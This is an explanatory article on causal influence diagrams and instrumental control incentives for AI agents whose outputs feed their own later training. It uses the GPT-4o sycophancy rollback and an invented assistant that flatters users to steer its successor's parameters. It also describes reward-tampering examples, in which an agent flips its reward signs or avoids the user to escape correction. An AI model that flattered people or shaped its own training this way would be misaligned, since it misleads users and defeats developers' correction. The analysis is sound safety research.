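# Causal influence diagrams of agents that affect their own later training

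## Causal models of an agent's choice

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision and its surroundings. It shows what an agent chooses, what information the agent has when choosing, what its designers score it on, and which of these cause which others. AI safety researchers use such diagrams to work out from a system's design which parts of the world the system would gain by influencing. This analysis matters more when the system's own actions supply the data for its later training.

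A chatbot can affect its own later training when users rate its replies and its developer trains the next version on the ratings. OpenAI has done something close to this. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people. OpenAI withdrew it and conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The company later attributed the problem to a combination of changes, which Futurism reported in *Flattening Flattery* had weakened its primary reward signal.

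Training on approval produces replies that win approval, which can explain GPT-4o's behavior without supposing that it was seeking high ratings. But a chatbot in this position could also raise its score by changing the people who rate it, and through their ratings it could shape its own successor. A reply might earn a thumbs-up because it was useful, or because earlier replies had made the user easier to please. These two cases look the same in a log of ratings. Telling them apart requires a model of what would have happened if the reply had had its effect through only one of these routes.

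### Functions, noise and interventions

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of variables, each computed by a function from its causes and an independent noise term. A variable $V$ with causes (or "parents") $\mathbf{Pa}^V$ and noise $\varepsilon^V$ has the equation $V = f^V(\mathbf{Pa}^V, \varepsilon^V)$. All the randomness comes from the noise terms, so once their values are fixed, the functions determine the value of every variable.

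*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a recommender system that shows a user posts $D$, either political or apolitical. The posts affect the user's opinion $O$, and both affect the number of clicks $U$. The designers want posts that suit the user's interests, but they do not want the system to polarise users so that their clicks become easier to predict.

Some invented numbers make the machinery visible. Let $D = 1$ stand for political posts and $D = 0$ for apolitical ones. Half of all users are impressionable ($\varepsilon^O = 1$) and the other half are not ($\varepsilon^O = 0$). The functions are

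$$O = D \times \varepsilon^O, \qquad U = 3 + D + 4O.$$

Clicks would also have a noise term, but here it is always zero. An impressionable user who sees political posts forms a strong opinion, $O = 1$, and clicks 8 times. Other users click 4 times on political posts. All users click 3 times on apolitical posts.

An intervention, written $do(X = x)$, replaces the function that normally determines $X$ with the constant $x$. It leaves every other function and the noise unchanged. This differs from observing that $X = x$. If a recommender tends to show political posts to people who already care about politics, then observing political posts on someone's screen is evidence that the person cares about politics, but forcing the posts onto the screen is not.

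The potential response $O_d$ is the value that $O$ takes after the intervention $do(D = d)$. For an impressionable user, $O_1 = 1$ and $O_0 = 0$.

A nested counterfactual feeds one potential response into another. Everitt and colleagues define $U_{O_d}(\varepsilon)$ as $U_o(\varepsilon)$, where $o = O_d(\varepsilon)$. Computing it takes two steps. The first forces the posts to $d$ and keeps only the resulting opinion. The second returns to the original model, in which the user sees whatever posts the system really shows, forces the opinion to the value from the first step, and counts the clicks.

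Suppose the system actually shows political posts and $d$ is apolitical. In the nested counterfactual, the impressionable user has the opinion they would have had after seeing apolitical posts, $O_0 = 0$, but still has political posts to click on, and so clicks $3 + 1 + 0 = 4$ times instead of 8. Users average 6 clicks in reality, 4 in the nested counterfactual, and 3 if the system had shown apolitical posts. Political posts therefore bring three extra clicks per user, two of which come from changing people's opinions. Comparisons of this kind underlie the instrumental control incentive, which is present when an optimal agent's expected utility depends on the effect its decision has through a given variable.

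The model uses functions and noise, even though ordinary conditional probabilities would be simpler, because both steps of the calculation have to concern the same user. The noise term carries that user's impressionability from the imagined world into the real one, which a table of probabilities for $O$ given $D$ cannot do.

The statistician Philip Dawid has long argued that this has a drawback. In *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014), he considers a person deciding whether to take aspirin for a headache. Experiments can show how long headaches last with aspirin and how long they last without it, but not how the two durations are related in one person, because nobody can both take aspirin and abstain for the same headache. Many different functions therefore fit the same data.

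The recommender has the same problem. Suppose that half of the users shown either kind of post form strong opinions. The posts may change nobody, or they may change everybody, so that each user who would form a strong opinion after one kind of post would not after the other. No experiment distinguishes these accounts. Yet for a user who saw political posts and holds a strong opinion, the nested counterfactual is 8 clicks on the first account and 4 on the second. The average over users is 6 either way, because the noise behind opinions is independent of the noise behind clicks and so only the share of strong opinions matters. This makes the ambiguity matter less for agents in these models, since they maximise expected scores. But the independence is itself an assumption about users that needs to be justified.

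Another old complaint is that one must already know some causal facts to recognise a clean intervention. The decision theorists Heckerman and Shachter, in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995), ask whether giving a person a large sum of stolen money, and telling them it is stolen, counts as an intervention on their wealth. For someone with a conscience it does not, because the gift also directly affects their happiness. Similarly, "set the user's opinion to $o$ and change nothing else" is well defined mathematically, but the modeller has to explain what doing this to a person would mean.

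### Decisions, utilities and what the agent can see

In an SCM every variable already has its function. An agent that nobody has trained yet has no function for its choice, and finding out what that function will be is the point of the exercise. A causal influence diagram (CID) leaves the gap open. It is a directed graph without cycles, in which every arrow stands for a causal relationship and every node belongs to one of three kinds:

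- *Decision nodes* stand for the agent's choices.
- *Utility nodes* take real numbers as values, and the agent's task is to maximise their expected sum.
- *Structure nodes*, or chance nodes in some papers, are everything else.

In the recommender, posts are the decision, clicks the utility, and the user's opinion a structure node.

An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which marks something the agent can observe before it chooses. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, give the example of a system that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve the user's fitness. The right intake depends on how active the user is, but the system sees only the step count from a fitness tracker. The diagram therefore has an arrow from physical activity to step count and an information link from step count to the recommendation,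 but no link from activity directly to the recommendation. The chatbot's decision is its reply, which has an information link from the conversation so far but not from the user's private opinion.

A CID gives the shape of the situation and no quantities. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws the same line for causal models in general: the SCM holds the functions and the noise distribution, while its diagram records only which variables may enter which functions. To compute anything one needs the quantities as well, and these make up a structural causal influence model, or SCIM (Everitt and colleagues pronounce it "skim"). Formally it is a tuple $\mathcal{M} = \langle \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{E}, \mathbf{F}, P \rangle$:

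- $\mathcal{G}$ is a CID whose variables each have finitely many possible values.
- $\mathcal{E}$ is a set of noise variables, one for each node.
- $\mathbf{F}$ contains a function $f^V$ for every node except the decisions.
- $P$ is a probability distribution over the noise variables that makes them mutually independent.

A policy fills the gap. It is a rule $\pi$ that maps the agent's observations to a choice, and it can randomise by using the decision's own noise term, $\mathcal{E}^D$. Adding $\pi$ to the list of functions gives an ordinary SCM, $\mathcal{M}_\pi = \langle \mathcal{E}, \mathbf{V}, \mathbf{F} \cup \{\pi\}, P \rangle$, where $\mathbf{V}$ is the set of all the nodes. Interventions and nested counterfactuals then work as before. An optimal policy is any $\pi$ that maximises the expected total utility $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}]$. In the invented example, "always political"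 earns 6 clicks on average and "always apolitical" earns 3. The optimal policy is the first, and it leaves half the users with strong opinions they would not otherwise have had, even though opinions are not part of the objective.

Designers often know the graph before they build a system, but they rarely know the functions in such detail. Most results in this field therefore concern whether some SCIM with a given graph would give the agent a certain incentive. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in their 2019 paper that this approach can overestimate incentives, since a graph may permit an incentive that the real system does not produce.

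### From many decisions to one

The definitions in the 2021 paper apply to a single decision, but a real recommender makes millions. The usual remedy is to pick one decision and fix the policies at all the others. Fixing a decision's policy gives it a function, which turns it into a structure node, so the chosen decision is the only node in the SCIM still without a function.

The incentives an analyst finds for one decision depend on the policies assumed for the other decisions. Suppose the system picks posts on Monday and again on Tuesday, and the analyst is studying Monday's decision. If Tuesday's policy is to show political posts to people with strong opinions, and such people click a lot, then Monday's choice can increase Tuesday's clicks by giving more people strong opinions. If Tuesday's policy is instead to show everyone the weather forecast, and people's opinions don't affect whether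 they click on it, that gain disappears. A claim about Monday's incentive is therefore incomplete without Tuesday's policy.

Everitt and colleagues note that a single decision node can also represent the choice of a whole policy in a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly in a changing environment. Because that node covers all of the agent's behaviour, the incentives found are those of the policy as a whole.

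The first method doesn't fit the chatbot well. It holds fixed the policy behind next month's replies, which assumes that today's reply won't alter that policy, but a developer who trains on ratings makes today's reply alter it. Researchers can drop this assumption by adding mechanism variables, which represent things like an agent's decision rule as separate nodes.

### Where the diagrams came from

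Influence diagrams predate causal influence diagrams. The decision analysts Ronald Howard and James Matheson developed the original diagrams in the 1970s to replace decision trees, which need a separate branch for every combination of choices and events. *Comment on influence diagram retrospective* (2006) traces their first use to 1973, in a model of political conflicts in the Persian Gulf that had too many scenarios for a conventional tree. The model was meant to put a value on information from the US Defense Intelligence Agency.

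The arrows in those diagrams stood for probabilistic dependence, which is not the same as influence. *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 1994) illustrates the difference with a bet on a fair coin. If the diagram includes only the bet and the result, and not the coin, it needs no arrow between them. The chance of winning is one half whether the bettor says heads or tails, so the result is independent of the bet. Yet on any particular toss, the bet determines whether the bettor wins. According to the same paper, decision analysts had largely avoided causal language until then because nobody had given them a precise definition of it.

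The precise definitions came mainly from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose work on causality supplied the structural equations and interventions described above. Dawid joined the two traditions in 2002 with his "functional influence diagram", which Everitt and colleagues credit as the origin of the SCIM. But in the same year he objected that using deterministic functions requires modellers to specify relationships they may know nothing about.

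Heckerman and Shachter had already used the term "causal influence diagram" for something weaker, requiring only that no variable change with the decision once its parents in the diagram are fixed. Everitt and colleagues show that this requirement is too weak for studying incentives, and their argument also applies to the recommender. Suppose each user's opinion simply copies the posts, and clicks depend on opinion alone. The true diagram then runs from posts to opinion to clicks. A second diagram has one arrow from posts to opinion and another from posts directly to clicks. Both diagrams meet Heckerman and Shachter's requirement and give identical probabilities for everything under every policy, but only the true one shows that the system gets its clicks by changing opinions. Someone using the second would conclude that the changes in opinion were a side effect.

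The arrows in a causal diagram need to be right, and statistics alone cannot ensure that they are. In *What Is a Causal Graph?*, Dawid (2024) warns against reading causes into arrows that only encode independence. For instance, the chains $A \to B \to C$ and $A \leftarrow B \leftarrow C$ encode the same independence. Causal meaning has to come from assumptions about what interventions would do. People who study AI systems have an advantage over epidemiologists here, because many of the arrows are design decisions. A developer knows that ratings feed into training because the developer built the pipeline. But developers, like everyone else, are guessing about how conversations change the people who have them.

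### Predicting a system instead of advising a person

For most of their history, influence diagrams were a tool for giving advice. Shachter's *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986) presented an algorithm that computes a diagram's best policy from the decision-maker's point of view. In *Influence diagrams* (2005), a professional analyst called them "indispensable" for building models with clients. The client supplies the beliefs and preferences and gets a recommendation, which they can choose not to follow.

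Everitt and colleagues reverse this setup. The decision-maker is now a machine learning system, its preferences are whatever training rewards, and the person using the diagram is an outsider trying to predict what the system will do. The same calculation can matter for different reasons. An analyst who finds that an observation is useless for a decision can delete it and find the best policy faster. Someone checking a system that screens job applications would treat it as a warning if an applicant's ethnicity turned out to be a useful observation.

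Predicting that a system will follow the optimal policy also requires assuming that training will find that policy, or at least get close. Advice doesn't need this assumption, because an adviser may recommend the optimal policy to a client who would never have found it alone. The 2019 paper concedes that perfect rationality is "almost always unrealistic" but defends it as the limit that increasingly intelligent systems approach. That defence is reasonable for a system under strong optimisation but weak for one that has barely explored its options.

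The same paper notes that CIDs also require the agent to reason as causal decision theory prescribes, by weighing what its action would cause, because a choice in a CID affects only what is downstream of it. An agent that treated its choice as evidence about upstream events, such as how its developers had trained it, might choose differently, and the diagram would not predict that choice.

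## Putting later training into the diagram

The recommender diagram ends at clicks, where the system gets its score, and leaves out anything the score affects afterwards. Early diagrams of AI systems often ended at the same point. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), which compared proposals such as learning a reward function from human feedback, presented the diagrams as a way to study incentives "before getting into the details of training". That works if training is over by the time the system acts. But if users' ratings of a chatbot are used to train its next version, a reply can affect the details of training, so the diagram needs nodes for them.

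### From this reply to the next version

When a chatbot replies during a conversation, the context $C_1$ is everything said so far, $A_1$ is the reply, and $R_1$ is the reward for that reply. An information link runs from $C_1$ to $A_1$, and arrows run from both to $R_1$, so in this diagram the reply can affect only its own reward.

As the conversation continues, the reply also affects the next context, $C_2$, which affects the next reply, $A_2$, and the next reward, $R_2$. These effects occur without any training and form the usual diagram of a Markov decision process, in which each action helps determine the next state.

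Training adds another route from the present reply to the later reward. Each stage of the developer's pipeline becomes a *training node*:

- *Logged data* $L_1$ is the stored copy of the conversation, with arrows from $C_1$ and $A_1$.
- *Feedback* $F_1$ is the user's rating, with arrows from the same two nodes. If the diagram has a node for the user's opinions, that node needs an arrow to $F_1$ as well.
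- The *reward model* $M_2$ is a network that the developer trains to predict ratings, so that it can score replies no user has seen. It has arrows from $L_1$ and $F_1$.
- The *next-period parameters* $\Theta_2$ are the numbers that make up the chatbot's next version. They depend on $M_2$ and on the present parameters, $\Theta_1$.

An arrow from $\Theta_2$ to $A_2$ completes the route $A_1 \to F_1 \to M_2 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to R_2$. If the developer also scores the later reply with the new reward model, the diagram needs an arrow from $M_2$ to $R_2$. The present reply could then raise the later reward by changing the reward model, without changing the chatbot.

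A CID cannot contain loops, so it represents this feedback loop by assigning each node to a time step. $\Theta_1$ produces $A_1$, which helps to produce $\Theta_2$, and no arrow runs back to $\Theta_1$. Drawing a learning process this way is called unrolling.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, unroll a reward function that can change while an agent is acting. In their example, an agent on a small grid can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and the designers want diamonds. Two numbers, each +1 or −1, set the agent's reward per rock and per diamond, and at the start they wrongly favour rocks. If the agent walks onto the user's square, the user corrects the numbers. If it walks onto a square that holds one of the numbers, that number's sign flips. An ordinary optimal agent sets both numbers to +1 and collects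 both rocks and diamonds.

In the diagram, a single arrow from the agent's action to the next reward function covers both visiting the user and flipping the numbers, so correction and tampering look the same. Everitt and colleagues have to distinguish them with a separate list of conditions that the designers relied on, such as the agent not walking around the user. They also model an agent that learns while it acts, whereas developers often gather data first and train afterwards. They expect many of their results to carry over to that case but have not worked out how.

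### How ratings reached GPT-4o

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had most of these nodes. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first fine-tunes a model on example responses from people or existing models. It then gives the model prompts, scores the responses with several reward signals, and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' clicks. Those users can only have rated versions that were already in service, so the replies of earlier models helped set the parameters of a later one.

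The arrows in a CID have no strengths, so the diagram cannot show the weakening of the primary reward signal that OpenAI suspected of causing the flattery. The new signal adds an arrow into $\Theta_2$, but the old signal's reduced weight appears only in the function that computes $\Theta_2$.

User ratings helped shape the model's parameters, but they also influenced the decision to release it, which a diagram of the training pipeline would not show. Before launch, OpenAI tested the model with a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other measures. Some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because the users' signals were positive.

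The link from one context to the next may also have contributed. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Its first remedy also worked through the context. Late on Sunday, April 27, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

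OpenAI also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which may well be a better target than an immediate click. But long-term satisfaction comes after conversations have had time to change the user, so a reply can affect it in more ways, including by changing the user's opinions and habits.

A product with a very large number of users has a causal path from ratings to parameters, whether or not a model ever exploits it.

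### An assistant with two possible replies

An example with invented numbers shows how this route can affect an agent's choice. An assistant can answer a user's question plainly or flatteringly. The developer's current scoring favours accuracy, so a plain reply gets a reward of 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8.

The user then rates the reply, and the developer trains on the rating. If the reply is plain, the user gives it a lukewarm rating, and the next version of the assistant is *strict*, so it points out users' mistakes. If the reply is flattering, the user gives it a glowing rating, and the next version is *lenient*, so it lets mistakes pass. A single rating would barely change a real model, so this one represents many. To keep the diagram small, one arrow from $F_1$ to $\Theta_2$ replaces the log and the reward model.

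The same user returns after the update, with the earlier conversation still in place. The context is now plain or flattering, depending on the first reply. The later reward depends on this context and on the new parameters:

| | Strict parameters | Lenient parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain context | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Flattering context | 0.5 | 1.0 |

A plain first reply leads to a plain context and strict parameters, for a total of $1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5$. A flattering reply leads to a flattering context and lenient parameters, for a total of $0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8$. An assistant that maximises the total will flatter, giving up 0.2 now to gain 0.5 later.

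The later gain requires both changes. If flattery changed only the context, the later reward would be 0.5, the same as after a plain reply. If it changed only the parameters, the later reward would fall to 0.4, because leniency raises the reward only with a user who has already been flattered.

### Three ways to draw the later reply

The example treats the later reply as the output of whatever parameters training produces. An analyst could draw the reply differently, and that choice determines whether the rating matters.

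In a planning problem, the later reply is usually another free decision by the same agent, so $A_2$ becomes a second decision node, with an information link from $C_2$ and no arrow from $\Theta_2$. The agent does better by answering strictly in a plain context (0.5 against 0.4) and leniently in a flattering one (1.0 against 0.5). The totals are again 1.5 and 1.8, so the diagram correctly predicts flattery. But it has no path from the rating to the later reward. The whole gain comes from the context in this diagram, so an analyst who relied on it would conclude that the assistant had nothing to gain from its ratings.

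The second option is to assume a policy for the later reply, as with the recommender that picked posts on Monday and Tuesday. $A_2$ becomes a structure node with a fixed function, and again no arrow comes from $\Theta_2$. If the analyst assumes strict replies, the plain opening does better, 1.5 to 1.3, but with lenient replies the flattering opening does better, 1.8 to 1.4. The prediction therefore depends on a guess about the later policy, which training is going to change.

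If we draw the later reply $A_2$ as an output of the trained parameters $\Theta_2$, it becomes a structure node with an arrow from $\Theta_2$. Only this version of the diagram has the path $A_1 \to F_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to R_2$.

| Treatment of the later reply | Arrow from $\Theta_2$ to $A_2$? | Total after plain | Total after flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free decision | No | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Assumed policy, always strict | No | 1.5 | 1.3 |
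| Assumed policy, always lenient | No | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Output of trained parameters | Yes | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The last row most accurately describes what happens to a chatbot. But a diagram can also describe what an agent is optimising, which may differ from what happens. Everitt and colleagues use this difference on purpose in the reward-tampering paper. They start from a proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which an agent judges the whole future by its current reward function, so it gains nothing directly from a more generous reward function later. This leaves open how the agent should expect its later self to act.

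One version of the agent expects its later actions to follow whatever reward function is in place at the time. Everitt and colleagues draw those actions as the decisions of a different agent, which creates a path from the first action through the next reward function to the next action. A changed reward function would lead the later agent to work against the present agent's aims, so the present agent has an incentive to preserve the current one. On the grid, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks.

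The other version plans as if it will choose all its later actions by its present standards, as in the free-decision drawing. This assumption is false, because the later actions will follow the later reward function. But the agent behaves better for making it, because it sees no benefit in avoiding the user, and so it gets corrected and gathers diamonds as intended. This result requires that the reward function have no direct effect on the surroundings and score only the state of the world. If, for example, an agent could win other people's cooperation by showing them a changed reward function, it would have a reason to change it.

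The diagram that fits a system depends partly on its learning algorithm. SARSA estimates an action's value from what the learner actually does next, while Q-learning calculates it as if the best available action will follow. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some forms of SARSA may therefore naturally take later changes into account, and that Q-learning may naturally ignore them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) uses two diagrams instead of one, partly to make the role of the machine learning system more explicit.

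### Decision rules as variables

The worked example draws $\Theta_2$ as an ordinary node, although its value determines how another node behaves. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) provides a general notation for such variables. Its *mechanised* causal models have two layers. The lower layer contains the ordinary variables, called object-level variables. Each has exactly one *mechanism variable* in the upper layer, written with a tilde, which represents how the object-level variable depends on its causes. For a decision $D$, the mechanism $\tilde{D}$ is the agent's decision rule. Arrows can run between object-level variables, between mechanisms, and from a mechanism to its own object-level variable. Mechanisms can form loops, as when two players' strategies respond to each other, but object-level variables cannot.

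Their introductory example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips on ice and ends up on the other side. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten, so going right gets the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%. If somebody starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will go left instead. The graph therefore has an arrow from the mechanism that places the cheese to the mouse's decision rule.

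The words "has a chance to learn this" distinguish two kinds of intervention. Intervening on a mechanism changes it in every round of a repeated game, so the learner can adapt. An intervention on an ordinary variable changes it in a single round after learning has finished, when the learner can no longer adapt.

Kenton and colleagues use this to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that is just the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A thermostat on its own is not an agent either, because it would behave the same way if its heater started cooling the room. But designers who knew about that change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent.

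The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent, because it would have produced a different policy if actions had different effects. The finished policy generally is not an agent, because its parameters are frozen. Language models are a plausible exception, since a chatbot with frozen parameters can read in its prompt that its replies now have different consequences, and may answer differently as a result. A system might therefore steer its own later training either because the training process favoured replies that have this effect, or because the deployed model worked out for itself that they do.

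To find agents by experiment, an analyst changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and records which ones respond. The analyst then cuts a variable's downstream effects to test whether the agent is after that variable or only uses it to get something else. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would have no reason to adapt to changes in how slippery the ice is. Its response to changes in the cheese's mechanism would survive the same test, because the cheese has no downstream effects to cut. When a response survives, Kenton and colleagues label the variable whose mechanism was changed a utility and the variable whose mechanism responded a decision.

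The procedure provably recovers the correct diagram under strong assumptions. For example, agents must always respond optimally, and the analyst must be able to give any mechanism any function. With a large chatbot, many of these experiments would require retraining it from scratch, so for now the procedure is more useful as a thought experiment.

In the worked example, suppose the developer stops training on ratings, so that the next version is strict whatever the user clicks. The best first reply changes from flattering (1.8 against 1.5) to plain (1.5 against 1.3). The assistant's decision rule therefore responds to the mechanism that turns ratings into parameters. Kenton and colleagues treat this kind of adaptation as a test of whether a system is trying to influence something or merely happens to affect it.

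#### From an unrolled graph to a mechanised one

The appendix to *Discovering Agents* shows how the arrows between mechanisms arise from learning. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among options, like a gambler at a row of slot machines, and learns from the payouts. Let $X$ be the choice and $U$ the payout, with superscripts for the round. The derivation has three steps:

1. Draw two rounds, each with its mechanisms. The decision rule for the second round, $\tilde{X}^2$, has arrows from the first choice, $X^1$, and the first payout, $U^1$.
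2. Remove $X^1$ and $U^1$ from the graph. The influence that passed through the payout becomes a direct arrow from the payout mechanism $\tilde{U}^1$ to $\tilde{X}^2$.
3. Merge the two rounds' mechanisms into $\tilde{X}$ and $\tilde{U}$. Observing a merged mechanism means observing its second-round value, and intervening on it means setting both values.

The remaining arrow, from $\tilde{U}$ to $\tilde{X}$, represents a gambler whose strategy depends on how the machines pay out. The first step contained an arrow from a single choice to the next decision rule, but the second step removed it. The notation forbids such arrows, which run from an ordinary variable to a mechanism. A mechanised graph can therefore represent a training process that adapts to how ratings work, but not one reply altering the next version.

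The notation can also represent one agent's decision rule affecting another agent's decision rule, and through it the first agent's own rewards, even when no single action does. For instance, raters might change their standards once they learn what a chatbot is generally like. Kenton and colleagues include an abstract example of this sort, but their assumptions rule out agents that plan around it, and their procedure then fails to identify the first agent as an agent.

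The labels also depend on which variables the analyst includes. If a diagram contains a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer and the accuracy of its readings, the blueprint is the decision. If the analyst leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. Likewise, in a diagram that includes OpenAI's choice to train on thumbs-up clicks, OpenAI is one of the decision-makers. If the analyst leaves out that choice, the procedure may attribute it to whatever part of the training pipeline the choice affected.

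### Drawing the learning itself

Ånestrand (2024) restores the missing arrows in *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective*, a master's thesis from Gothenburg. Ånestrand calls an arrow from an ordinary variable to a mechanism an *update edge*, and allows one only where the influence persists at every later time step. In a chatbot, a rating that alters the parameters would get an update edge, while a remark that affects only the next reply would get an ordinary arrow.

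The thesis's main example is a miniature version of training on thumbs-up clicks. A learner sees one of two situations, takes one of two actions, and receives a reward of 1 or 0. Its decision rule consists of two numbers, the probability of taking action 1 in each situation. Both start at 0.5. A reward of 1 raises the probability of the chosen action in that situation by 0.05, and a reward of 0 lowers it by 0.05. The situation, action and reward therefore all have update edges to the next decision rule.

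The action also affects which situation comes next. For some settings, the best action in each situation always leads back to that same situation. A learner that happens to master one situation first then stays in it and never learns what to do in the other. Its early actions determine which data it will learn from, even though its update rule only takes the present reward into account.

Ånestrand then derives a *temporally abstracted model*, which describes the system after learning has converged. Convergence means that the decision rule has stopped changing and the surroundings have reached a stationary distribution, in which the probabilities stay the same from one step to the next. The model contains every end state that meets these conditions. The learner above has more than one, so a question about what it will do can have several answers. Ånestrand leaves the probability of each end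 state to future work.

The converged model suits questions about what kinds of behaviour training can settle into. The unrolled model is needed to ask whether a particular reply will shift the next version, because the converged model does not record the early actions that led to one end state instead of another. Convergence is also a strong assumption for a commercial chatbot, given that OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o within a year of its launch. Ånestrand argues that the converged model can still give qualitative insight when a system changes slowly enough. Convergence also does not guarantee that there is an agent to analyse, because a decision rule can settle on a value that serves no purpose.

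Ånestrand's thesis notes that if an agent is myopic, meaning that it cares about outcomes only up to some time limit, its diagram can stop at that limit without losing anything relevant to the agent's choices. In the worked example, an assistant that cared only about its first reward would answer plainly, because 1.0 is more than 0.8, and a diagram ending at $R_1$ is enough to predict this correctly. The limit has to come from how the developer trains the system, so drawing a shorter diagram does not make an agent myopic. If an agent instead learns to discount the future gradually, the diagram needs enough periods that the discounted rewards after the last one are negligible.

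### Training outside the graph

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) keeps training out of the diagram and treats it as a separate procedure that produces an agent. The paper asks whether developers can train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things the developers cannot check. Its CID covers the system's surroundings and answer, and the utility that serves as the training objective.

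Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a function from circumstances to policies. Given any change in the probabilities that govern its surroundings, the agent returns a policy for the changed world. For example, a weather-reporting system that learns its wind gauge has jammed would stop repeating the gauge's "no wind" and estimate the wind from its other instruments. This definition makes agents adaptable, which Kenton and colleagues say a frozen policy generally is not.

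Developers choose an objective that depends only on what they can observe. They then build a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, each row of which records the circumstances, the policy in use, the observations and the resulting utility. Finally, a training algorithm $\alpha$ turns an initial agent $\Gamma_0$ and the dataset into a new agent:

$$\Gamma_1 = \alpha(\Gamma_0, \mathcal{D}).$$

This makes it easy to ask which agents a given dataset could produce. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, without mistakes, and developers train a system on the labels. The system may learn to judge whether code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. Either system would score perfectly in training, but the two would give different answers about code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method that favors neither system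 may produce the one that imitates the evaluator, even if every evaluation in training was correct. They represent this by giving the evaluator its own node between the truth and the utility.

The separation limits what the diagram can show about an agent that affects its own training. In the worked example, the first reply would be part of a row in $\mathcal{D}$, and the strict or lenient assistant would be $\Gamma_1$. No utility in the diagram depends on $\Gamma_1$, so the diagram cannot show whether the first reply led to more reward by changing $\Gamma_1$. To show this, an analyst would have to add the dataset and the new agent to the graph as nodes, connected by the function $\alpha$, and add the rewards that the new agent later earns.

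## When an agent gains by influencing its own training

In the worked example, the assistant earns a total of 1.8 for flattery and 1.5 for a plain reply. Flattery changes both the later conversation and the assistant's later parameters, and the totals do not show how much each change contributes. The instrumental control incentive (ICI) tests for one of these contributions at a time.

To test for an ICI on the later parameters, $\Theta_2$, we keep the flattering reply and the flattered user, but give the next version of the assistant the parameters that a plain reply would have produced. These are the strict parameters, which earn 0.5 with a flattered user, so the total falls from 1.8 to $0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3$. The assistant therefore gains 0.5 from its influence on its own parameters, so there is an ICI on them. Without that influence, flattery would earn less than a plain reply, which earns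 1.5.

For a decision $D$, Everitt and colleagues define an ICI on a variable $X$ by comparing two utilities. In terms of their difference, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U} - \mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D\,] \neq 0.$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the total utility when the agent follows an optimal policy $\pi^*$, and the context $\mathbf{pa}^D$ is everything the agent observes before choosing. The second utility, $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$, is the total utility under the same policy and context, but with $X$ set to the value it would have had under the decision $d$. The agent's actual decision still has all its other effects. In Pearl's terminology, the expected difference is a natural indirect effect of the decision on utility through $X$.

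In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the test by imagining two copies of the agent's decision. One copy affects the world only through $X$, and the other has all the remaining effects. If the first copy affects the agent's utility, $X$ has an ICI. For the assistant, the first copy would determine the later parameters, and the second would determine what the user reads.

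"Instrumental" means that $X$ must be a means to utility. If every optimal policy changes $X$ but no utility depends on $X$, the change is a side effect and there is no ICI. AI safety researchers have long argued that agents with very different goals would all benefit from gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) presents the ICI as an attempt to make this idea of an instrumental goal precise.

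### Which contexts and which alternatives count

The two papers that introduced the concept differ on how to choose the context and the alternative decision $d$ in the formula. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), which calls the concept a "control incentive", requires that for every optimal policy there is some context of positive probability, and some alternative decision, for which the expected difference is nonzero. The 2021 paper fixes a context first and requires a nonzero difference there for all optimal policies, but it does not specify how to choose $d$.

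When an agent makes a single decision, fixing the context first doesn't change whether an incentive exists in some context. Suppose every context had an optimal choice without the incentive. The agent could combine those choices into one policy, which would also be optimal and would lack the incentive in every context, so the 2020 condition would fail too.

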